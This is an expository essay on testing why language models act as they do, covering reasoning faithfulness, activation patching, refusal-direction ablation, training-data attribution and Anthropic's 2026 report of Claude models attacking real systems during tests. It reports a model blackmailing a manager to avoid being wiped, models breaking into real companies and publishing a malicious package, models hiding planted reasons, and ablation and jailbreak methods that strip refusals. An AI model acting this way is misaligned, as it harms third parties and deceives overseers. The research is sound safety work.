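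In a follow-up, *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single piece of reasoning is not enough to support any claim about why a model acts as it does, because it is only one random draw among many. Regenerating a sentence once isn't enough either, because the same thought may reappear a few lines later, so they keep regenerating until it no longer does.

Their main example is a test in which an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that a manager is having an affair and will wipe the assistant at 5 p.m. Some models blackmail him. These models' reasoning can include sentences that seem to state a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". In all four models, such sentences disappeared after about one to four regenerations, and removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by only 0.001 to 0.003 on the scale above.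 With two possible outcomes, 0.002 is roughly the difference between 50% and 53%. Sentences in which a model worked out a plan had more effect.

Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't claim that the models have no drive to preserve themselves. The emails about the wipe are still in the prompt after the sentence is removed, and a motive might influence the model without appearing in the text. But the result shows that the stated motive is poor evidence of what produced the blackmail.

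Macar and colleagues also used regeneration to study hints. They took reasoning that a model had written with a hint in the prompt but that didn't mention the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt and let the model continue from later and later points in that reasoning. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, and no single sentence accounted for the rise. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, was 30% less common when the hint was present. They describe this as nudged reasoning, in which the written steps are real but the hint affects which ones the model takes.

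Names on job applications seem to work similarly. When Qwen3-8B judged résumés that differed only in the name, the sentences it wrote in its reasoning statistically accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women's and White men's names. A sentence calling the candidate overqualified can itself push the model towards rejection, but the name influences which sentences of this kind the model writes.

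### A counterfactual scored as a forecast

The statement "I would have approved a claim for €500" is about a decision the model has already made, but the auditor checks it by submitting a claim for €500 now. The auditor therefore scores a counterfactual explanation as a forecast, which Dawid's argument allows. His argument also allows regenerating a sentence, which compares the outcomes of new runs with and without that sentence.

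Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, build the forecast into their definition. They count an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. They asked 18 models for decisions and explanations about matters such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. Five other models then predicted each model's decision in a similar case, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is

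(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 82%, for instance, it removes 7 of the 25 points of error and scores 28%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Some of them could not have scored 100%, because their answers varied from run to run. Even a predictor who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have scored only 78%.

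A model's explanations of itself also scored 1.7 to 4.3 points higher than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. This is the best evidence here that the explanations contain some self-knowledge and are not just sensible remarks about the task. The film reviews don't provide such evidence, because nobody compared the models' edits with an outsider's. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a related test with human predictors as well as models, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues describe the results as positive.

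Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve, so the men died in both cases.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues think that hint tests will become less useful because hints no longer mislead better models. Their own test doesn't require tricking the model, but its results depend on which related cases the researchers choose, and an average score offers little protection against a rare but serious false explanation.

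Developers can also train models to improve this kind of score. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded reasoning from which a second model could predict the answer to a changed question. A model could follow a hint or ignore it, as long as its reasoning was accurate about the hint's influence. A monitor's score at detecting the influence of hints rose by 35 points out of 100, but accuracy on more general changes to the question rose by only 2. The training also didn't carry over to hints that argue against an answer. The models may have learned mainly to report one familiar kind of influence.

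### Whether the stated reason was at work

A good forecast is enough for a claimant who wants to know what to change before she applies again. But if she contests the refusal, she needs to know what decided her own case, which she cannot learn from a successful forecast.

Suppose a claim has no receipt and an odd date. The model refuses it every time, because of the missing receipt in half the runs and because of the date in the other half. After refusing this claimant, the model gives the missing receipt as its reason. When the auditor adds a receipt, half the new runs end in approval. She learns that receipts matter, which will help the next claimant, but the date may still have decided this case. The saved reasoning is better evidence because it comes from the original run, though it may leave out the real cause, as hint tests show. Regenerating the reasoning with fresh random draws again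 shows only what tends to happen.

The check can also reject a true explanation. If a model refuses any claim that lacks a receipt or a police report, and a claim lacks both, adding the receipt won't change the refusal. The missing receipt was still a sufficient reason to refuse.

One way to know what influenced a particular run is to plant the influence yourself. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to avoid Einstein. Some versions gave an extreme reason, hatred of humans, and others a plausible one, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. Across 50 such lists, the share of answers that included the expected item fell from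 over 99% to between 7% and 44%. The researchers then asked the models why they had left the item out. The table shows how often the models gave the planted reason as their own.

| Model | Extreme reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | 1.0% | 14.2% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 17.9% | 70.9% |

Otherwise the models usually made something up, such as a wish to cover a range of fields. Hao and colleagues call this concealment, but the experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. The planted text contained an instruction to avoid Einstein and a reason to avoid him. Qwen3-235B left out the expected item in about 92% of runs with the extreme reason and 93% with the plausible one, so the instruction may have caused nearly all the omissions. If so, hatred of humans was not why Einstein was missing, and a model that didn't mention it omitted a reason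 that had made no difference. However, the wish to cover a range of fields was not the cause either.

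## Editing a model's internal activity to explain a refusal

An auditor with a copy of a model can change the numbers it computes on the way to an answer and see the effect on the answer, so she doesn't have to rely on the model's explanation of itself. Suppose a model refuses to write an email that impersonates a bank to steal passwords, but writes it after the user adds that the email is for a film script. The auditor wants to know what differed inside the model the second time.

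### Removing and swapping activity

A language model turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and an MLP block, which works on each token separately. Every head and block adds its output to the list. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, ending in probabilities for the next token.

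To ablate a component, the auditor replaces its output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and lets the rest of the model carry on. She can also ablate a direction that runs through the whole list. To find a refusal direction d, researchers subtract the average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones, and scale the result to length 1. They then replace each list h with

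h′ = h − (h·d)d

which removes whatever part of h points along d. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that this suppresses refusals in several models. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, did the same with two small ones. Phi-4-mini had refused 95% of harmful requests and now refused 12%. For Llama-3.1-8B the share dropped from 87% to 2%. Removing a random direction made almost no difference.

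Activation patching copies activity from a model's run on one prompt into its run on another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this takes three forward passes. In the email case, the auditor runs the model on the plain request and on the film version, and saves the activations from both. She then runs the film version again, but replaces one component's output with the output it had on the plain request. The model recomputes everything after that component.

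She might measure the result by the logarithm of the odds that the reply begins with "Sorry" rather than "Sure". Suppose this is +3 for the plain request, −2 for the film version, and +1 for the film version with the swapped output. The swap then closes three of the five points between the two prompts, or 60% of the gap. If the reply can only begin with one of those two words, the swap raises the chance of "Sorry" from 12% to 73%, compared with 95% for the plain request.

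This swap tests whether the component's output is enough to bring the refusal back. The reverse swap, which puts the film version's output into the plain request, tests whether the refusal depends on the component's original output. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports both kinds of swap for heads that detect harmful content. In five of six models, replacing these heads' output with their output from a neutral prompt weakened later heads that push towards refusal, and replacing it with their output from a harmful prompt strengthened them. The swaps accounted for 20–35% of the gap in one direction and 39–71% in the other.

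The choice of replacement value also matters. If a component's activation is 6 on a harmful prompt and 2 on a harmless one, patching in the harmless value lowers it by 4. Setting it to zero lowers it by 6, to a value it may never take on either kind of prompt. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts such edits on a scale where the harmful value is 1 and the harmless value is −1. Zero is then at −2, so an auditor who thinks she has only switched the component off has moved it past the harmless value.

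### A ladder of claims about refusal

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers who study the insides of models often claim more than their experiments can show. They apply Pearl's three levels to refusal. At the level of association, a researcher finds that the activations in a layer predict whether the model will refuse. This shows that the layer carries information about refusal, but not that the model uses that information. At the level of intervention, a researcher edits the activations and the refusal rate changes. This shows what the edit does on the prompts tested, but not that the edited part is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. At the counterfactual level, a researcher takes one jailbreak that worked and asks which change in the activations would have made the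 model refuse.

Their table of methods contrasts what researchers would like to conclude with what the evidence supports.

| Method | Desired conclusion | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| **Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features** | The features are the model's own unique set of concepts | The features reproduce the activations well, as other sets might |
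| **Automatic descriptions of features** | The feature stands for the concept described | The description predicts when the feature is active |
| **Circuit discovery, a search for the components behind a behaviour** | This circuit is a key cause of the behaviour | Ablating the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts |

Joshi and colleagues also compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them, and found that about 54% could be read as claiming more than the method supports. The share drops to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count as overclaiming. These figures are rough because a language model did the labelling and people checked only some of it. Joshi and colleagues say the figures measure the risk that readers will misunderstand, not whether the findings are right.

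They conclude that counterfactual claims "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision", meaning data in which someone has varied the relevant concept on purpose.

### An exact answer for one forward pass

In its refusal example, the same paper allows an auditor to conclude that "For this forward pass, the intervention would have caused refusal." That is a counterfactual claim, and it's hard to see how it could be both allowed and unverifiable. The paper explains that ordinary patching makes the change but, without a structural causal model, can't infer the background factors behind the original run and hold them fixed, as the rest of Pearl's procedure requires.

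Dawid's objection from medicine doesn't seem to apply to a single forward pass, just as it doesn't apply to a fixed credit-scoring rule. Ahmad and colleagues treat the pass as a deterministic structural causal model in which the prompt is the only outside variable. The auditor has the prompt and the weights, so she has no background factors to infer. When she runs the film version with one output replaced, she gets what the model would have computed, apart from rounding.

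Joshi and colleagues are right that an auditor must say what she holds fixed. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) changed the output of early attention heads, which shifted the model's leaning towards refusal. When they also reset later MLP blocks to their original values, much of the shift disappeared. An auditor who freezes the later blocks will get a different result from one who lets them respond. But the two results are answers to different questions, and she can compute both.

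Sampling brings back some uncertainty. The swap in the email case raised the chance of "Sorry" to 73%, so whether this reply would have begun with "Sorry" depends on the random draw, and on whether the auditor keeps the original draw or makes a new one. If the model instead always picks the most probable token, the reply would have begun with "Sorry", and the auditor can let it continue to see whether it refuses.

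Even an exact counterfactual may explain very little. Adding enough of the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests, so for most failures, some edit would probably have produced a refusal. The auditor learns more from a modest edit, such as setting a component to the value it had on the plain request.

### Whether the edit changed only one concept

The auditor may want to report that the film story stopped the model from recognising harm. This claim goes beyond her numerical results, because it interprets the internal activity she edited as recognition of harm.

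Weng and colleagues' results show how easily such a name could be wrong. They compared 18 pairs of models before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Harmfulness was already readable from the activations before this training, and the training didn't make it systematically more readable. But in all 18 pairs it strengthened the MLP blocks' push towards refusal on harmful prompts. On some jailbreaks, the models showed weak signs of both recognition and push, while on others they showed stronger recognition with a weak push. The film story could have worked in either way, and an edit that restores the refusal doesn't by itself show which.

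A model may also have several "refusal" directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes directions found from 11 sets of prompts. The directions were geometrically distinct, but pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect on its refusals.

An edit can also change more than refusal. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), four models generally did worse on ordinary reasoning problems after researchers removed the refusal direction. Same-noise counterfactuals can reveal such side effects in individual texts. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) tried removing the direction from Llama-3.1-8B to reduce mistaken refusals, such as declining to translate an alarming sentence. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%, and mistaken refusals fell by less. The activations behind the mistaken refusals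 differed from task to task, although the refusals looked alike in the model's output.

It is best to treat a component's name as a set of predictions about its behavior. If an attention head detects harm, it should activate on harmful requests in other languages but not on an innocent request that contains the word "kill". The auditor can test these predictions, but a single reply that changes when the head's activity is edited is only weak evidence for them.

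### When a backup takes over

Aaron Mueller (not the Scott Mueller of the drug dispute) is one of Joshi's co-authors. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), he argued that counterfactual tests systematically miss some causes when one component can perform another's function.

Suppose components A and B can each add 4 points to a refusal score, and the model refuses if the total is above 2. A's activity normally keeps B inactive.

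| | Output of A | Output of B | Total | Reply to the plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing removed** | 4 | 0 | 4 | refuses |
| **A removed** | 0 | 4 | 4 | refuses |
| **B removed** | 4 | 0 | 4 | refuses |
| **Both removed** | 0 | 0 | 0 | complies |

If one component produces a refusal and a second would produce it in the first one's absence, an auditor who removes one component at a time will conclude that neither matters. Philosophers call such cases preemption. For example, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's rock would have, so the bottle would have broken without her throw. Removing single components reveals the main one only when the backup makes up for just part of the loss, although Mueller thought the method would still work in cases of preemption.

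He also discussed overdetermination, in which two causes act at once and either alone would have been enough to produce the effect. He noted that nobody had yet demonstrated this in a large language model. The effects of simultaneous causes in these models usually add up, so removing one cause noticeably reduces the total effect.

Mueller advised switching components on as well as off. On a harmless request, where A and B are both inactive, setting either one's output to 4 makes the model refuse, so this test detects both.

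Now suppose both components are inactive when the model is given the film story. Setting either one's output to 4 would have produced a refusal, so an auditor could truthfully name A's inactivity or B's as the cause of the failure to refuse. But patching in outputs from the plain request would identify only A, because B was inactive there too.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later measured backups in a real model. They studied how GPT-2 small, an old model, completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads contribute most to choosing "Mary" over "John". The model's original preference for "Mary" is 2.57, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects of all these heads would suggest.

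Gong and colleagues proved that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component when components are tested one at a time in the intact model. They propose removing the main heads and then checking which other heads become more important. This method ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. However, the auditor must already know the main heads. She can't try every combination, because even a model with 234 heads and blocks has 27,261 pairs and about 10⁷⁰ possible sets.

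Ahmad and colleagues doubt that anything takes over when part of a model is removed. Suppose part A adds 6 points, and part B subtracts a third of whatever A adds. The total is 4, and removing A brings it to 0. The loss is 4 instead of 6, which looks like a repair of 2 points, but B has simply stopped subtracting because A adds nothing. To distinguish the two explanations, they varied the strength of a signal that four models use to judge statements true or false. Of 81 later parts of the models, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those counteracted it. In GPT-2 small's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test did the same.

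A single ablation can't separate these accounts, because it gives only one point on the line. An engineer who wants to predict what happens without A may not care which account is right. Someone explaining the original refusal should care, because B was doing nothing at the time on one account and pushing the model toward compliance on the other.

### Findings on new prompts

A result for one prompt is useful to an engineer only if it holds for other prompts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether such results hold across prompts, using five models and six tasks, including addition and school science questions. For each task, they identified the most important components in each of 1,000 examples and selected those that were among the most important in at least half of them. They then removed the selected components while the model answered 200 new examples.

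With the main search method, about 89% of a typical example's important heads and blocks belonged to the shared set. For most tasks, removing this set hurt accuracy on new examples more than removing a random set of the same size. But removing the set found for a different task did almost as much damage, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. For individual neurons, by contrast, removing a task's own set did 29 points more damage than removing another task's, but the shared set held only about 4% of a typical example's important neurons. None of the tasks involved refusal, but an auditor who traces a refusal to certain heads and blocks should still check whether the model also needs them for arithmetic.

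She also shouldn't assume that another search would find the same parts. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models. The circuits contained different connections but worked nearly as well on one another's prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes two sentences in the same grammar task whose circuits shared only 13% of their connections. It warns that a circuit found on one sentence may push the model's output in the wrong direction on another.

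The refusal direction did carry over to a new topic in Goel and colleagues' study. They computed it from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, with none about suicide or self-harm, then tested it on social media posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. These people needed support and were not asking for dangerous instructions, but the models sometimes refused to engage with them. Removing the direction cut Phi-4-mini's explicit refusal rate from 20–31%, depending on the dataset, to below 1%.

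### Repairing the model or explaining the failure

The replies were worse than that result suggests. Goel and colleagues had another model check them for 29 faults, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. They also tried adding labels describing the post and written instructions from clinicians, without editing the model's internal activity. The table gives the results for Reddit posts, in a sample that deliberately included every post the model had refused.

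| | Refused or deflected | Named the risk of suicide or self-harm | Had at least one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phi-4-mini, unchanged** | 35.3% | 49.8% | 44.7% |
| **Phi-4-mini, refusal direction removed** | 18.6% | 38.4% | 71.4% |
| **Phi-4-mini, with instructions** | 1.7% | 100% | 2.9% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged** | 34.0% | 73.7% | 48.2% |
| **Llama-3.1-8B, refusal direction removed** | 0.3% | 52.6% | 71.9% |
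| **Llama-3.1-8B, with instructions** | 0.5% | 100% | 2.8% |

Although the direction did contribute to the refusals, removing it was a bad repair. As in the decision-theoretic view, a developer choosing between these options needs to know their average effects over the prompts it expects. It doesn't need to know whether the direction is the model's concept of refusal, or how the model would have responded to a particular person last week. It would want better evidence of these average effects than one model's grading of another.

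Monitoring requires even less, because activations that only predict a failure are enough to raise an alarm, provided they keep predicting it when users change their prompts. Weng and colleagues combined a score for recognising harm with a score for the push towards refusal, and used both to decide when to add a safety reminder before the model answered. Across eight models, using both scores led to fewer total errors (successful jailbreaks plus mistaken refusals) than using either alone. Investigators can also take internal readings after an incident, as Anthropic did when Claude models attacked real systems during tests.

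To explain why the model wrote the bank email, the auditor has to edit that particular run. Averages over many jailbreaks aren't enough, because a component that restores refusals on 90% of them may have played no part in this one. After the edit, she can report that the model would have refused the film version if the component's output had been set to its value on the plain request. A developer could use that as a clue about where to look for a fault.

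Someone who lost money to the email would probably ask whether the model would have refused if its developer had trained it with reasonable care. Editing one activation can't show whether it would have, because different training would have changed the weights throughout the model.

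## Tracing an output to the training data

Suppose a builder asks a chatbot about himself, and it answers that a court once convicted him of fraud. The claim is false, but it appeared in a blog post in the training data. He wants to know whether the model would have given this answer if the post had not been there.

An auditor can test the effect of a prompt by editing it and running the same model again. To test the effect of the post, the developer would have to train a new model without it. Training starts from random weights and goes through the documents in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. If the retrained model doesn't mention fraud, the reason may be the missing post or chance differences between the runs.

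### From retraining to a formula

Leave-one-out retraining defines the influence of a document z on some measurement m as

m(model trained on all the data) − m(model trained on all the data except z)

The measurement is usually the model's loss on the output, which is lower when the model assigns the output a higher probability. Scoring every document this way would take one training run per document.

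Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They come from the statistics of the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to neural networks in 2017. They ask how the trained weights would shift if z counted slightly less, and extend that shift to removing z altogether:

predicted rise in the loss on the output = (1/N) · g_outputᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

N is the number of training documents. The gradient g_z lists how the loss on z changes as each weight changes, and g_output does the same for the output. The Hessian H describes how sharply the average training loss curves, which determines how far the weights move when one document is removed from training. A document scores high if learning it also makes the output more probable.

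The formula works well for a simple model, such as one with a single weight that learns the average of 100 numbers. If the average is 5 and one number is 15, the formula predicts that removing it lowers the weight by 0.1. The actual decrease is 10/99, or about 0.101.

For a language model with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, H has about 15 quadrillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The derivation also assumes that training ended at the lowest point of the loss, which neural networks rarely reach. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) points out that the standard fixes change what the formula estimates. Other methods follow the training run step by step and calculate how a small change in one document's weight would have affected the final model.

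### How well the estimates match retraining

Researchers check these methods by leaving out some data, retraining, and comparing the actual changes in the model's output with the predicted ones. They usually report a rank correlation, which is 1 if the actual and predicted changes are in the same order and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

The best results come from tests that keep the model's starting weights and the order of the data fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom (*MAGIC*, 2025) compute the exact effect that a tiny change in how heavily each document is weighted has on the end of the run. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, 2026) tested this method on another model, along with a version that handles 500 outputs with 100 passes through the training run instead of 500. Deng, Hu and colleagues (*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*,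 2026) left one example out of a single training step and kept everything else the same.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, instead averaged over the randomness in training. They trained a small model 2,550 times, with and without each of 50 examples, using 50 random seeds.

| Test | Model | Data left out | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ilyas and Engstrom, exact** | Gemma-2B | random 1% | 0.97 |
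| **Chen and colleagues, exact** | GPT-2 type, 92 million weights | random 1% | 0.995 |
| **Chen and colleagues, cheaper** | the same | random 1% | 0.55 |
| **Deng and colleagues** | GPT-2 | one example, one step | 0.73–0.84 |
| **Deng and colleagues** | Llama 3.2-1B | one example, one step | 0.28–0.67 |
| **Li and colleagues** | GPT-2 small, 124 million weights | one example, average of 50 seeds | 0.40 |

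All of these tests started from a model already trained on language and traced outputs only to the data used in its further training. The near-perfect method takes three to five times as much compute as the training run for every output it explains. Retraining models with 7 and 70 billion weights would have taken too much compute, so Li and colleagues checked whether one more training step on the highest-scoring examples made the output more probable. This tests the effect of adding data rather than removing it.

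Sindlinger and colleagues trained models from scratch, on up to 5.6 billion tokens. One model, trained on Wikipedia, got about 660 of the 3,221 tested facts right. They then removed the sentences that mentioned both things a fact connects, such as Paris and France, along with many that mentioned only one. A model trained on the remaining text still got about 400 of the 660 right. The filter missed some sentences, and they trained only one model of each kind, so the missed sentences or chance may explain part of this result. But a model can evidently learn a fact from many places. Leaving out one document may therefore change nothing, just as removing one component of a model may change nothing when another takes over.

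For the 261 facts that disappeared, the researchers looked at the ten sentences with the highest influence scores. With their most consistent method, only 19% of these sentences mentioned both things, and 66% mentioned just one. So the builder could find that the top-scoring documents merely contain his name.

### Influence as a difference between distributions

*Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* found in 2021 that leave-one-out scores were extremely sensitive to the random starting weights. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, answer that leave-one-out "is not broken, just noisy". They treat a training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models, and define a document's influence as the difference between the distributions with and without it. Removing one document from a large dataset changes the distribution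 so little that detecting the change takes many runs.

Removing a data point can change how much a model's predictions vary between training runs, as well as their average. In a simple curve-fitting task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs. A developer who wants repeatable results would care more about the neighbour.

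This closely resembles how Dawid sets up a decision, because the two distributions are forecasts about training runs the developer could actually carry out.

*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the average effect is not enough to choose which document to remove. Removing one document always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another has a 10% chance of raising it by 1 point. Both have the same average effect. A developer that trains once and wants a guaranteed gain should remove the first. One that trains 20 models and keeps the best should remove the second, because there is an 88% chance that at least one model will gain the full point. In both cases, the two distributions contain all the information the developer needs to choose.

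Ilyas and Engstrom ask how "this specific model" would have behaved with different data. They fix all the randomness in training, so their answer is a same-noise counterfactual for a whole training run.

### Six seeds and one deployed model

In an invented example, the developer trains small models with six seeds and measures how often each one accuses the builder of fraud. It then repeats the six runs without the blog post. Training uses documents in batches of eight, so removing the post leaves a gap. The developer can leave that batch with seven documents, as Li and colleagues did, or move every later document up one place, which changes all the batches that follow.

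| Seed | With the post | Without it, gap left open | Without it, gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 12% | 8% | 27% |
| **2** | 31% | 27% | 14% |
| **3** | 22% | 18% | 30% |
| **4 (deployed)** | 45% | 41% | 18% |
| **5** | 18% | 14% | 8% |
| **6** | 34% | 30% | 41% |
| **Average** | 27% | 23% | 23% |

The post raises the average by 4 points, but the standard deviation between seeds is 12 points. If the runs with and without the post had used unrelated seeds, the estimate of 4 would have a standard error of about 7, so the real average effect could easily be zero. Reducing the standard error to 2 would take 72 runs of each kind. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, gives the general rule that halving the error takes about four times as many models. Leaving a gap where the post was removed means far fewer runs are needed here, because every seed then shows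 the same difference.

The developer deployed the model from seed 4, which accuses the builder 45% of the time. Without the post, the same seed gives 41% or 18%, depending on how the developer fills the gap in the batch. The two columns contain the same six percentages in a different order, so the average effect and the spread are the same in both. But for this model the post added either 4 points or 27, so the builder's answer depends on a choice he has no reason to care about.

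If the developer didn't save the seed, the uncertainty is the same as in the aspirin example. Assuming normal distributions, the expected effect of the post on the deployed model is 22 − 18ρ points, where ρ is the correlation between a run with the post and the matching run without it. The expected effect is 4 points if ρ is 1 and 22 points if ρ is 0.

Panda and colleagues measure a document's influence by how well someone could tell from the result whether the document was in the data. The post scores 4/12, or one third, on their scale. A person who saw only one model's accusation rate, and knew the post had an even chance of being in the data, would guess correctly about 57% of the time.

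These numbers measure how often a model makes the accusation. Whether the model would have made it in the builder's own conversation also depends on the random draws during generation.

### What the developer, the contributor and the builder need

A developer deciding whether to drop the blog from its next training run needs only the distributions. The developer's task is easier than the builder's, because a whole blog usually has a larger effect than one post. If dropping the blog lowered the accusation rate by 20 points, six runs with the blog and six without would probably be enough to detect the drop.

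Auditors can use influence scores to choose which sources to test, but the scores can't replace the test. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers filtered or reweighted language models' training data. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, add that a document's past contribution differs from its future value. Data that built an ability may be redundant once the model has it, and other data may become useful only later.

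Coalson and colleagues ran an experiment on a model with 160 million weights. Removing the 10% of documents that scored highest for toxic output reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Suppressing particular tokens during training worked far better, reducing toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. The removed documents had scored high partly because of common words that also appear in harmless text.

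The builder may instead want the developer to remove the post's influence from the deployed model, which researchers call unlearning. An auditor can check whether the edited model behaves like a typical model trained without the post, and doesn't need to know exactly what this model would have been without it. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, adding the shift predicted by an influence function to a trained model's weights gives approximately such a typical model. In practice the edit may only hide the information. Matlin and colleagues cite work in which suppressed knowledge came back after the model trained on unrelated facts, and in which unlearning damaged neighbouring knowledge. So the auditor should also test the edited model after some further training and on related questions.

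How contributors should be paid depends partly on what the parties agree to reward. Suppose two newspapers report the same fact, and knowing it is worth €10 to the developer. Leaving out either newspaper alone changes nothing, so both would get nothing under leave-one-out scoring. Under the Shapley value, which averages what each newspaper adds over every order in which the two could join, each would get €5. That seems fairer, but the Shapley value is a rule for sharing money and doesn't identify which newspaper the model learned from.

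Paying contributors by score also gives them a reason to cheat. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) studies contributors who manipulate their scores while their data remain useful. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes a problem for honest contributors, who are outsiders and can calculate their share only from what the developer discloses. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that inaccurate scores could lead to unfair compensation and "unwarranted blame".

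Proving that the post caused the chatbot's answer is the hardest of these tasks. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, a 2026 paper on image generators, cautions that attribution scores alone don't establish copying or a right to compensation. In the invented example, even models trained without the post accuse the builder 23% of the time, perhaps because other pages repeat the story. A court couldn't calculate an exact probability of causation from the two averages.

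The builder would have a much stronger case if models trained without the post never made the accusation. The deployed model's rate of making it without the post would then be zero, whatever the value of ρ and however the developer filled the gap. Dawid and Senn noted this exception for drug trials, and it may be common for text that appears in only one place, such as an invented court case number. If the chatbot gave such a number, the builder's best evidence would be a search of the training data that found the number only in the blog post.

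## Why Claude models attacked real systems during tests in 2026

In 2026 several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into other people's computers during tests of their hacking skills. Anthropic had long records of what the models had read and written, and it could re-run the models from any point in those records. Few people who investigate the cause of a past event have so much to work with.

Each attack happened in a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises. No prompt specified which systems were out of bounds. The table lists the four incidents that Anthropic described in an assessment published in September.

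| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs** | attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and copied and altered user records | it lost access |
| **Claude Mythos 5** | published a malicious package in a public software repository, where 15 outside machines installed it | the session timed out |
| **An internal research model** | broke into another company's system after its own target shut down | it recognised a real company and stopped |
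| **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** | broke into a stranger's machine after its target became unreachable and its attempt to quit failed | it used up its budget |

Anthropic found the first three incidents in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in August. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It has studied the first three in depth.

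### The July account and the September one

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test. On this account, the models had been told there was no internet access, so they took the real systems they found for part of the exercise. Anthropic also found it encouraging that the internal model, the newest of the three, stopped once it realised its target was real.

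This explanation depends on the counterfactual that the models would have held back if they had known they were attacking real companies. The evidence for it was mostly the models' own reasoning, in which Mythos 5 kept referring to a simulation.

In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied on the models' statements to make such strong claims about what they believed. It now blamed the attacks on two faults in the models as well as on the open connection. One was biased reasoning, a tendency to explain away signs that the internet was real. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when this could do harm.

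To test for bias, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident, Mythos 5's reasoning had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. For evidence from the period when the internal model was testing whether the internet was real, the corresponding figures were 66% and 31%.

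The comparison is a little unfair, because the copies had not read the prompt that ruled out internet access. Someone told by the organisers that everything is simulated has reason to interpret a realistic web page differently. But Mythos 5 should have trusted that assurance less as the evidence against it accumulated, and it went on for more than 1,800 actions.

### Cutting and editing a transcript

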